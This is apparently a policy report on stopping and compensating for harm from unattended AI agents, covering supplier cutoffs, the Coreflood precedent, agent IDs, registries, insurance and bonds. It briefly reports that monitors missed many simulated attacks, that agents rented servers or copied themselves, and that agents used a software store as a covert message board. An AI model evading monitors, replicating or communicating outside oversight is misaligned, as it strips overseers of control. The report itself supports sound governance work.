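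The only other way to undo a completed transaction is to change the ledger itself. Marino and Juels acknowledge that this has happened at least once on Ethereum. In 2016, after a thief took more than $50 million of ether from an investment fund, most of the network agreed to move the money to a contract from which investors could recover it. A minority refused and kept using the old ledger, which still supports a separate currency. No regulator could count on such agreement for an ordinary fraud.

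### The case against more control

Public ledgers expose people in ways that bank accounts don't, because once someone connects an address to a name, anyone can see that person's other payments from it. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs against the Treasury, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Another plaintiff, Kevin Vitale, started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. The Treasury accepted in a 2026 report to Congress that people can use mixers for legitimate financial privacy, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

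Privacy is a strong argument against banning mixers or treating all their users as suspects. It is a weaker argument against freezing a particular wallet on good evidence, which governments already do with bank accounts.

**Wrongful freezes.** Cryptocurrency payments arrive without the recipient's approval, so a stranger can send tainted money to an innocent person. Willett noted that recipients of money from Tornado Cash could become liable without their knowledge or consent. If a rule automatically froze every address that received money from a harmful agent, the agent could disable a competitor by sending it a dollar. Freezing only the traced amount would be safer, but USDC's list blocks whole addresses, so issuers would have to change their software. The first freeze could also lapse after three days unless a court extended it, so that regulators could act quickly on incomplete evidence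 without leaving a mistake in place for months.

In November 2021 a thief sent a bZeroX developer an infected document, obtained the keys to two versions of its service and took about $55 million. The Ethereum version was unaffected because the DAO already controlled it. Developers can therefore have a sensible security reason to give up control, even when doing so makes a regulator's job harder.

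Developers can reduce this risk by separating the power to pause from the power to move money. Someone who steals a pause key can then interrupt the service or demand a ransom, but cannot take the deposits. Requiring three of five keyholders to agree would make theft harder, but reaching three people in an emergency at night might take hours.

**Reasons not to allow changes.** Users of an immutable contract can read its rules and know that no manager can rewrite them or take the money. This helps strangers trade without trusting each other or relying on a court. A compulsory pause key would force them to trust the keyholder and any government that could give the keyholder orders. But nobody can repair a faulty immutable contract, so immutability suits short, well-tested programs better than ones an agent has just written.

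A regulator could set rules for companies that supply wallets to agents without changing how it treats existing immutable contracts. Coinbase, for example, offers developers a wallet kit called AgentKit. The rules could require suppliers to include a default spending limit and to require a person's signature before an agent can raise that limit or publish a contract that accepts money from the public. Someone determined to avoid these rules could use free software instead, but the rules could still prevent mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 transfer, which a $1,000 limit on each payment would have blocked.

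## Which companies can cut off an agent whose operator cannot or will not?

Almost every AI agent depends on companies other than its operator. If the operator has died, has disappeared or refuses to act, a regulator may still be able to stop the agent through those companies, much as it can freeze a stablecoin through the issuer. This is difficult because an agent usually has several suppliers, and each sees only the part it supplies.

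### One agent and its suppliers

Suppose a freelance designer sets up an agent to run an online logo shop. The agent runs on a rented server and calls a hosted model. The shop has a web address and email, payment and printing company accounts. The designer dies, and nobody else has the passwords. The agent keeps trading, and after a fault in its records it starts sending past customers demands for money they do not owe.

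| Company | What it can see | What it can cut | Time to cut | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going to and from the model | The account's access to the model | Minutes | The program, and instructions the model has already given |
| Cloud host | Who pays for the server, and its traffic | The server or its connection | Minutes | Copies elsewhere, and all outside accounts |
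| Domain registrar | Who registered the web address | The address, and email that uses it | Minutes to a day or more | The program and its other accounts |
| Email provider | Messages and logins | The mailbox | Minutes | Messages already sent |
| Payment company | The account holder and all payments | Money in and out | Seconds to minutes | Completed payments, and money held elsewhere |
| Printing company | The orders it receives | Its own service | Seconds to minutes | Everything else |

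The times are rough estimates for the technical step alone. Suspending a web address can take longer because other computers keep the old entry for a while. Withdrawing a model from everyone also takes longer than closing one account, as Anthropic found in June.

Finding the right company may take longer than cutting off the agent. A customer who receives a false demand can see the shop's email and web addresses and look up the registrar, but cannot tell which model wrote the message or where the program runs. The companies that could stop the agent itself may therefore be the last to hear about the problem. The payment company could help, because its records show which host and model provider the agent pays.

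Even a company that can read an agent's messages may not recognise a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Only eight of the attacks were caught every time, and half were never caught. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary faults may be easier to spot. Still, a regulator should not assume that a model provider will notice a harmful agent before its victims do.

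For the dead designer's agent, the cloud host is probably the best company to ask. If it suspends the server and there are no other copies, the agent stays stopped because nobody is left to restart it. A living operator who refuses to stop an agent could restart it elsewhere, so several companies would have to close that operator's accounts and refuse to open new ones.

The order in which companies cut off the agent also matters. The payment company should act first so that customers cannot pay the false demands. The host should then freeze the server and keep a copy of its contents, which show who received a demand and who paid. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy such records. Cutting off the agent does not recall messages already sent, so someone has to tell the customers to ignore them.

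When agents work as a group, the company that runs their shared communication channel can split them up without stopping any of them. After the OpenAI agents used a software store as a message board in July, Perez added the communication channel to his list of places to intervene.

### A duty to be able to stop, and a power to order it

Any of these companies could cut off the agent under its own terms of service, but it would lose a paying customer and might face a lawsuit if it did so wrongly. Perez found that no AI law obliges the companies behind an agent to cooperate in stopping it. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement does not have to cover what they must do for each other in an emergency.

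Perez would first require the companies that control each part of an agent to keep the technical means to stop it, and to use them when the regulator orders it. Before deployment, the companies would need to agree on a plan that binds everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the agent.

He would also give the agency that oversees the system an emergency power over infrastructure. It could order cloud hosts, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a specified activity, if this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, is aimed at the companies that operate the largest models. Under Perez's proposal, each order would:

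- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons and be open to prompt review;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met.

For the logo shop, an order might freeze one server and one payment account for a week and let the designer's executor apply to reopen them. But false demands for small sums might not count as serious, imminent harm, so regulators would also need a slower, ordinary procedure, with notice, for abandoned agents that are a nuisance rather than a danger.

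The advance plan would suit a hospital or a bank better than a designer with six suppliers. Small operators could rely on standard contract terms that name an emergency contact and specify when each supplier will suspend service. Neither a plan nor a contract can list companies that the agent signs up with later, which is a good reason to place the duty on suppliers directly.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "agent channels" that separate agents' traffic from other traffic. If harmful instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a booking site could close its agent channel and still take bookings from people. Sites could attract agents to the channel by letting them make more requests there. The proposal works only if most agents use the channel, and Chan and colleagues warn that agents will have less reason to do so as they get better at using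 ordinary websites.

### Coreflood: a court order that reached infected computers

Botnet takedowns are the closest precedent for stopping software through the services it needs. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In one early effort, the body that coordinates internet addresses brought together antivirus companies, domain registrars and service providers to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. The group relied on goodwill. Perez cites a participant who recalled that it could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

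In April 2011 the US government used a court order against a botnet called Coreflood. Its software recorded what people typed, stole their passwords and took over their online banking sessions. The botnet had been running for almost a decade and had infected more than two million computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*.

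Computers infected with Coreflood regularly contacted the criminals' command servers for instructions. The malware kept collecting passwords when it got no reply, so seizing the servers would not have been enough, and the government needed permission to send replies in the criminals' place.

Prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants, alleging fraud and illegal interception of communications. They also obtained warrants to search the servers and to seize 29 domain names that infected computers used to reach those servers. On 12 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that allowed the government to reply to infected computers in the United States with a command to stop Coreflood. eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* reports that officials seized five command servers and set up two substitutes.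 The command stopped Coreflood but did not uninstall it, so the program ran again when a computer restarted. It then requested instructions, and the stop command could be sent again.

The substitute servers received nearly 800,000 requests from US computers on 13 April and fewer than 100,000 a week later, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*. Prosecutors told the court that the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90% in the United States. That figure is uncertain because one computer could send several requests a day, according to eWeek. The stop command may also have caused part of the fall in requests, since a stopped program sends nothing until the computer restarts.

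The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size of International Botnet* gives two reasons why the Coreflood botnet shrank. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus software caught up with it. The FBI and internet providers also notified victims, who removed it from thousands of computers. In one hospital network, Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of 14,000 computers, and stopping it let staff concentrate on repairs instead of trying to prevent further data loss. The court order gave owners time, but they still had to remove the software. The court later issued a preliminary injunction so that the government could continue the operation.

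The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", according to Krebs on Security. The government let owners opt out and promised not to look at anything stored on their computers. Those limits would be useful in any similar order against AI agents, because a regulator may be interfering with the equipment of people who have done nothing wrong.

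### Where an agent differs from Coreflood

A regulator should order the host or model provider to cut off an agent's service, which either can do whether or not the agent program accepts commands. The regulator should not expect to command the agent directly, the way the FBI commanded Coreflood. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that Coreflood was an old botnet that did not check who was giving it orders, whereas many newer botnets did.

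Agents are easier to stop than the Coreflood malware in one respect. Coreflood kept stealing passwords when its servers did not respond, but an agent program cannot choose its next action without a response from a model. A model provider can therefore stop an agent by refusing it service, provided the agent has no other model available.

An agent can be harder to stop when an operator deliberately runs it on their own computer, because there is no cloud host to ask and the operator may refuse to help. By contrast, most owners of computers infected with Coreflood wanted to be rid of it and cooperated once they knew about it. A court can still order an agent's operator to stop, but someone has to find the operator first.

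Coreflood also had no lawful use, so officials could stop every copy they reached. A model provider or cloud host has many lawful customers, so an order against a harmful agent has to single out that agent. This is difficult today because agents send no equivalent of the requests that identified computers infected with Coreflood.

### Identifiers for agents

Existing technical labels do not identify an individual agent across services. Agents built from the same release share a digital fingerprint of their model weights, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes, so the fingerprint cannot distinguish one from another. A login key identifies a customer to one service, but other services cannot use it to recognise the same agent.

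*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique code and information such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance had started. In one example, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services. Each service can block the agent only from its own systems. If the agent has an ID, the services can all report the same agent to the company running it, which can investigate and shut it down.

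In another example, an agent starts several others to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records their IDs, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably also trace the agents through internet addresses, so here the ID would mainly save time.

The logo shop example shows a weakness in attaching IDs to sessions. The shop's program might start a new session for every email, or use models from two providers that would each see only part of its activity. For stopping an agent, it would be better to give the ID to the agent program and have it present that ID to every supplier. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that operators who run their own systems would need an easy way to get IDs. They suggest a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, but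 leave the details to later work.

An ID does not by itself identify a responsible person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that identifiers could link an action to an agent's user, developer and deployer. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues describe "identity binding", or verifying someone's legal identity and linking it to the agent, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. For the logo shop, that link would identify the designer, who has died. The record should also name someone else with authority to stop the agent, such as a business partner or an insurer.

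Identifiers are of little use until many services recognise them, so the first companies to adopt them would pay for a system that did not yet work well. Companies would also have to protect identifiers against forgery and theft. A stolen identifier could lead to an accusation against an innocent user, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on an identifier alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale.

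An ID can compromise a person's privacy even if it contains no name. Companies could learn a lot about its user by comparing their records of the same ID, as advertisers do with cookies. A government could also force a company to reveal who was behind an ID, which might deter whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues reply that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only when needed, as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues would also focus any ID requirement on important uses, such as large payments and contacting people.

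An intermediary would keep the name private but would not stop companies from comparing activity. To make routine tracking much harder, it could issue a different ID for each service and keep the only list that connected them. Services would then have to send complaints through the intermediary, which would be slower.

**Private computers and foreign hosts.** An agent on a private computer or a foreign server may have no ID, but a bank or telephone company can ask for one wherever the agent runs. Chan and colleagues recommend that services limit agents without IDs, for instance by accepting fewer requests from them, rather than block them. That is sensible while IDs are experimental, though a bank could reasonably refuse a large transfer from an agent without one.

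### Registration as a condition of doing business

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, proposes a national registry for the most capable AI models in *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023). Developers would confidentially give the registry information such as training data, known capabilities, test results and safeguards. It would be illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model or its services, which would make many companies check AI systems without the need for a large inspectorate.

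The registry could cut off a model by deregistering it, after which no business could lawfully buy the model's services. Hadfield compares this to how banks must check their customers, and employers must check that workers have permission to work. Those companies do most of the checking at their own expense because they face penalties otherwise. She also expects the threat of losing the market to discourage investment in unsafe models.

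Deregistering the model behind the logo shop would be a crude way to stop one agent, because it would cut off every other business that used the model, as the Fable 5 withdrawal did. A regulator could adapt the idea by registering the operators of unattended commercial agents. Hosts, payment companies and registrars would check the register before opening an account and at intervals afterwards. If they checked once a year, an agent could keep its accounts for up to a year after its operator was deregistered, whereas a daily check would reduce this to a day.

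Hadfield says that a registry based on disclosure could be cheap to set up. A regulator should also count the cost to buyers, who would all have to check the registry. Customers might also mistake registration for approval. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that TRUSTe-certified websites were less trustworthy than others. If a regulator does not test the information it registers, it should say so plainly.

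Registering models raises few privacy concerns, since the information comes from companies and stays confidential. Registering operators raises more, because it would create a list of people who use agents. Regulators could require registration only for agents that trade with the public, whose operators often have to register a business anyway, and exempt people who use an agent for their own email.

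Hadfield's ban would not stop someone from privately using model weights they already have, because they would not be buying, selling or giving anything away. She accepts that some people will cheat, but says the police would at least have a law to enforce. She also says most foreign developers want to sell in large markets and would register to do so. That is persuasive for a company seeking customers, but less so for a developer who releases a model for free and earns nothing from the country concerned.

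A suspended registration also needs a time limit or a clear way to reinstate it. Perez notes that a 2026 version of Hadfield's proposal has no time limit, whereas orders under the emergency power he proposes would expire.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Regulators could require cloud hosts to verify a customer's identity before renting out a server, as banks do before opening an account. The check would give investigators a person to contact. It would also hinder agents that try to rent servers by themselves, as the early replication tests suggested.

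The threshold for these checks depends on what the regulator wants to stop. Running a leading model takes a lot of computing power, so a rule for large customers would cover it. The logo shop's program could run on one of the cheapest servers because it does little more than send text to a model elsewhere. A rule meant to catch abandoned agents would therefore have to include small accounts, but it could be limited to customers who say they run an unattended agent or whose servers regularly call a model.

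Hosts could ask customers once a year to confirm that someone is still responsible. A single check at the start would not have helped with the logo shop, because the designer was alive then and passed it. If a host asked a million customers and 2% missed the message, it would have 20,000 accounts to follow up, most of them probably lawful. It should send reminders to a second contact, then slow the service, and suspend the server only if nobody answers. It should also keep the data so that a customer who was on holiday can resume work.

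Hosts can also reduce the harm from cutting off an agent by mistake if they give every agent its own identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends separate identities so that a customer can limit or revoke one agent's access. The host could then suspend a faulty agent without shutting down the customer's whole business. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, also recommends credentials that expire.

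Identity checks would cost hosts money and delay new customers, and the burden would be greatest for the smallest hosts. The checks would also create more collections of identity documents for thieves to steal. To limit this, a specialist company could do the checks and tell the host only that a real, identified person is responsible. A court could still obtain the person's name if the agent caused harm.

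Checks at cloud hosts do not apply to private computers, and a foreign host may not make them. The agent may still need a hosted model, a payment account or a domestic web address, and the companies that provide these can make their own checks. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its operator's computer and deals only with foreign services would face none of these checks, and only the operator or the authorities in the country where the computer is located could stop it.

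### Off-switches in processors

The most ambitious proposal is to build the control into the processors that run AI models, so that the processors would stop working unless their authorisation was renewed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed such operating licences in 2024.

Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS said they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to defeat them, Axios reports. Chip licences for stopping AI therefore remain a proposal. Nvidia launched a hardware-level product called Sentry in September 2026 to monitor and quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries, but it is not a public licensing system.

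A chip licence would be a poor way to stop the logo shop, because its program does not need specialised processors and the chips running its model also serve many other customers. Licences would be more useful against someone running a stolen or dangerous model on a large group of chips, though a fault in the renewal system could stop lawful work.

A licence need not reveal what a chip is calculating, but its issuer would probably learn who had the chips. Requiring two independent bodies to approve any refusal to renew a licence would reduce the risk of political misuse. Foreign chips made without the feature would remain outside the system, so CNAS says that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all of them included it. The proposal therefore depends on an international agreement as well as better engineering.

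## Who pays when an agent causes damage and no one controls it?

Closing the dead designer's logo shop stops the false demands, but it does not return the money customers have already sent. Customers cannot sue the agent, because courts do not treat software as a person that can owe money. They need to find a person or company that is legally responsible and can afford to pay.

### Whose act was it?

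English law takes a typical approach. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable for anything. No one is vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Except in some product cases, the victim must show that a person or company was at fault. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects courts to adapt existing rules to AI gradually.

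The logo shop's customers could claim against the designer's estate on the grounds that nobody was supervising the agent. They could also claim against the supplier of the agent program or the model provider if either had sold a seriously flawed product, though the estate, the supplier and the provider could each blame the others.

Blaming the AI itself has not worked well as a defence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm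 autonomously, though they can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

Some legal scholars look to agency law, which governs people who act for others. Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it as a guide but does not claim that it already applies to software. In US common law, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for wrongs the agent commits within its authority or the principal later approves. Principals are also liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. The designer authorised the agent to sell logos, not to make false demands, so the claim against the estate would probably rest on poor supervision.

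Kolt warns against copying the rules on principals' liability directly to AI agents. A principal's liability depends partly on control, so an operator could reduce its liability by supervising the agent less. Principals are also liable only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's behaviour can be hard to foresee. Kolt would instead ask who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The ability to prevent harm is a sound basis for liability. Relying on resources is more troubling, because a rich model provider could end up paying for a mistake in a customer's records. It would be fairer to consider resources only when choosing among those who contributed to the harm.

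Kolt also points out that agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care, so a specialised AI agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general one. Large developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller companies, which could make less safe ones. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that work of this kind relies on common law and leaves out other legal traditions, including civil law, which most of Europe uses.

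### The operator may not know what the developer knows

Reed and colleagues studied how the UK's online platform rules, the UK's financial services rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act apply to autonomous AI. These rules deal mainly with regulatory penalties, but victims seeking compensation face a similar problem because knowledge of the risks is split between companies. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the operator using it may not know those weaknesses. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, and some faults appear only when products from several companies work together. An operator can therefore be responsible for risks it doesn't understand or control.

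Reed and colleagues would keep the operator primarily responsible but extend some duties to its suppliers. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms to get commitments from companies they outsource work to, such as to disclose problems and provide access to data. Cloud companies responded by offering financial firms special contract terms. A freelance designer lacks that bargaining power, so a regulator would have to impose similar duties on suppliers directly.

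Liability can also discourage monitoring. Reed and colleagues observe that an operator that watches its agent closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. A legal duty to keep logs would help, provided courts could hold missing logs against the operator.

Qu and colleagues point out that responsibility becomes harder to trace as an agent copies and modifies itself. The developer can then say that its product was sound at release, and the operator can say that it never chose the agent's new strategy. If the operator has disappeared, the victims may have nobody to ask what happened.

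### Current rules in the EU, Britain and the United States

The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in late 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). National law therefore still governs most liability for AI. The main exception is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers defective products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It requires victims to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect once the victim has shown that it is likely.

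The directive treats software as a product, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect arose after sale, but it loses this defence if the defect results from software within its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

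Even so, the directive would not help the logo shop's customers. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for other financial losses, and it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover some published models. A developer that can still update its software remains responsible for later defects, which gives it a reason to give up that ability. The Tornado Cash ruling created a similar incentive.

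The new rules may also arrive late in some countries. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had passed the necessary national law by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country passes its law, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive in a claim against a private company.

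In Britain, strict product liability usually covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes extending it to software and AI systems however they are supplied. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

Liability in the United States falls mostly under state law on negligence and defective products. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether they were liable. The plaintiff in that case could identify a company to sue, which might not be possible when a self-sustaining agent causes damage.

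### An operator too poor to be careful

Liability gives people a reason to be careful only if they have enough to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an agent could cause $5 million of damage and its operator has $500,000. If it does, $4.5 million of the loss falls on others, even if the operator is clearly liable and pays everything it has.

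Suppose there is a 2% chance of this accident each year, and a monitoring service that costs $40,000 a year would halve that chance. The service is worth buying, since it prevents an average of $50,000 of damage a year (1% of $5 million). But for an operator that can lose only $500,000, the service reduces its own losses by an average of just $5,000 a year.

The table assumes that the operator is liable whether or not it was careless, and that insurance covers the full $5 million at a premium that includes nothing for the insurer's costs or profit.

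| Situation | Average yearly cost without monitoring | Average yearly cost with monitoring | Does the operator buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can pay $5 million | $100,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Operator has $500,000 and no insurance | $10,000 | $45,000 | No |
| Compulsory insurance, cheaper with monitoring | $100,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance at one price for everyone | $100,000 | $140,000 | No |

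Shavell found that the problem is less severe if operators are liable only when careless. An operator that bought the service would then owe nothing after an accident, so it would save $10,000 instead of $5,000, which is still too little in this example.

Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can check how careful the operator is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, insurance may make an operator with $500,000 of its own less careful, because the operator no longer risks losing even that. Making the operator pay the first $500,000 of any claim would only restore the incentive it had without insurance.

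Insurance also affects whether people run a dangerous agent. If an agent causes an average of $100,000 of damage a year but its operator's expected liability is only $10,000, the agent would seem worth running without insurance if it earned the operator $30,000 a year. A $100,000 premium would make it unprofitable, which is the right result because the agent does more damage than it earns.

A bond is money that the operator sets aside, or a guarantee that it buys from a company called a surety. It protects victims if the operator spends its savings or vanishes before they win their case. But an operator with $500,000 would need a surety to post a $5 million bond, and the surety would have to judge the risk much as an insurer does.

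A bond of less than $5 million can still make the operator careful. Under strict liability, the monitoring service pays for itself once the operator has $4 million at stake, since 1% of that is $40,000. A regulator that wants every victim paid in full still needs the full $5 million.

### Why insurers may refuse

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Motor insurers have records of millions of accidents. Few comparable records exist for unattended agents, and a new model or tool can make last year's data irrelevant.

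Many insured agents may also fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents like the one in the example and collects $1 billion in premiums. If their accidents are unrelated, it can expect about 200 claims, costing $1 billion. If the agents all use one model and a faulty update makes them fail, the claims could reach $50 billion. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

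A law that requires insurance in effect bans any agent that no insurer will cover. That may be acceptable for the most dangerous agents, but not for one that orders office supplies. Regulators can make ordinary agents easier to insure by limiting what they can do. If a bank stops an agent from spending more than $5,000 a day, the insurer can calculate the most it could lose through the agent's payments. Insurers could also cap their cover, but victims would then bear any loss above the cap.

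### Bonds for abandoned oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that gas and salty water don't leak out. By then the well earns nothing, and a small company may prefer to go bankrupt. US regulators therefore require the company to post a bond before drilling, and they return it after the company plugs the well. If the company abandons the well, the government can use the money to plug it.

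The Bureau of Land Management set minimum bonds for wells on federal land in the 1950s and 1960s and left them unchanged for decades. A company could post $10,000 for one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state or $150,000 for all its wells in the country. With the statewide bond, a company with 100 wells might post only $250 per well.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the bonds oil and gas companies post to cover cleanup on federal land averaged about $2,100 per well. Plugging a well and restoring the site cost about $20,000 in its low-cost scenario and $145,000 in its high-cost one. Of the bonds it could match to wells, 84% would not have covered the work even at the lower cost. A company has little reason to spend $20,000 to recover a $2,100 bond. Taxpayers have paid for much of the shortfall, and in 2021 Congress provided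 $4.7 billion to deal with abandoned wells. The Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bonds in 2024 to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, but the Interior Department put that rule under review the following year.

Better-designed bonds can work. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil companies to avoid clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially. Some of them also produced less or closed, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. A similar rule for AI agents could also shift business from small companies to larger ones, which would be unwelcome if a few large companies came to dominate the market.

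A bond for an agent should grow with the number of copies, because a single payment covering any number of them would repeat the mistake of the statewide bonds for oil wells. The regulator should also review the bond whenever the agent changes hands. Oil companies often sell ageing wells to smaller companies that cannot afford to plug them, and an operator could pass on an unprofitable agent in the same way.

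Every oil well will need plugging, at a roughly predictable cost, but an agent may cause no damage or a great deal. A modest bond suits the predictable work of closing the agent's accounts, informing its customers and confirming that it has stopped. For the logo shop, this work might cost $2,000, and a $3,000 bond would give the designer's executor a reason to do it. Insurance is better suited to rare, expensive accidents.

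### Should an agent be a legal person?

A company can own property, sign contracts and be taken to court, although it is not human. Supporters of limited legal personality would give some agents a similar status, for practical reasons. Qu and colleagues explain that a court needs a stable target for an order or a compensation claim, and a self-sustaining agent may have no operator to provide one. An agent with legal personality could hold money, pay fines and carry insurance or a bond, without having human rights such as the right to vote.

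In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

The main objection is that someone could set up an agent with $1,000, collect its profits and leave victims to sue the agent. People have used companies in much the same way. In the 1966 case of *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York pedestrian hit by a taxi sued a man whose ten companies each owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that dividing the fleet in this way was not enough to make the owner personally liable. An agent's owner could divide a business among thousands of copies of the agent at almost no cost.

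Supporters could answer that an agent should get legal personality only if it carries enough insurance. That would protect victims, but the protection would come mostly from the insurance, which a regulator could require from the operator without creating a new kind of person. Legal personality helps only when no operator is left, and even then a court may not need it. Maritime courts, for example, have long been able to seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner never appears.

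### Claims on the agent's money and on those who profit

Qu and colleagues propose a compromise that resembles the seizure of a ship. Legal obligations would attach to the agent's assets, so a court could freeze or seize its funds to pay victims. People who materially helped deploy the agent or benefited from it would remain liable for the rest, especially if they left out required safeguards.

Suppose an agent causes $5 million of damage and has $800,000 in its wallet and a $1 million bond. Victims would receive $1.8 million from the wallet and bond, and could pursue the agent's backers for the other $3.2 million. Recovering the $800,000 depends on someone being able to freeze the wallet, which is often impossible for cryptocurrency that no company issues. A bond held by a bank or surety is more dependable.

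How easily victims could find the backers depends on where the profits go. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, the agent and its copies share one wallet with the developer. In the second, each copy keeps its own wallet and pays the developer a share of its surplus. Both leave a trail of payments to someone who benefits. In the third, every copy keeps all its income, so there may be no beneficiary to pursue.

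The proposal needs a narrower definition of help. If renting out a server were enough to make a cloud host liable for $3.2 million, hosts would refuse to serve agents. A fairer rule would cover a host that skipped a required identity check or kept serving an agent after a credible warning. Beneficiaries' liability should also depend on what they knew. An investor who knew nothing about the danger might have to return only what the agent had paid them. That would be too lenient for an investor who knew, because someone who expected to be caught half the time would still profit on average.

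Liability will not deter everyone who might release an agent, but victims could still receive compensation from a common fund. In Britain, motor insurers pay for such a fund for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The EU directive allows but does not require governments to use or create such schemes, preferably without public money, when a liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

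A compensation fund for damage caused by AI agents could charge model providers and cloud hosts a levy based on how many unattended agents they serve. Careful companies would complain, with some justification, that they were paying for careless ones, so the levy should be lower for companies that verify their customers. The fund should also be able to recover its payments from the person who released the agent, if investigators identify that person.

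## How should essential services prepare for a shutdown, or for one that fails?

Hospitals, utilities and public agencies that rely on AI need a plan for losing it, because a compensation fund can replace lost money but cannot undo a missed operation or help a pensioner buy food this week. They could lose the AI because a government halts the system, the provider fails, or they have to stop a dangerous agent themselves. The plan also has to cover a halt that comes too late or leaves some agents running.

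### Why an abrupt stop can cause harm

A refinery holds materials at high pressure and temperature, sometimes in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power without accounting for this may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. In what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, trained operators instead follow a set order of steps to bring the plant to a safe state. If they miss an alarm, automatic equipment closes valves once a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical barriers provide protection if that equipment fails. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

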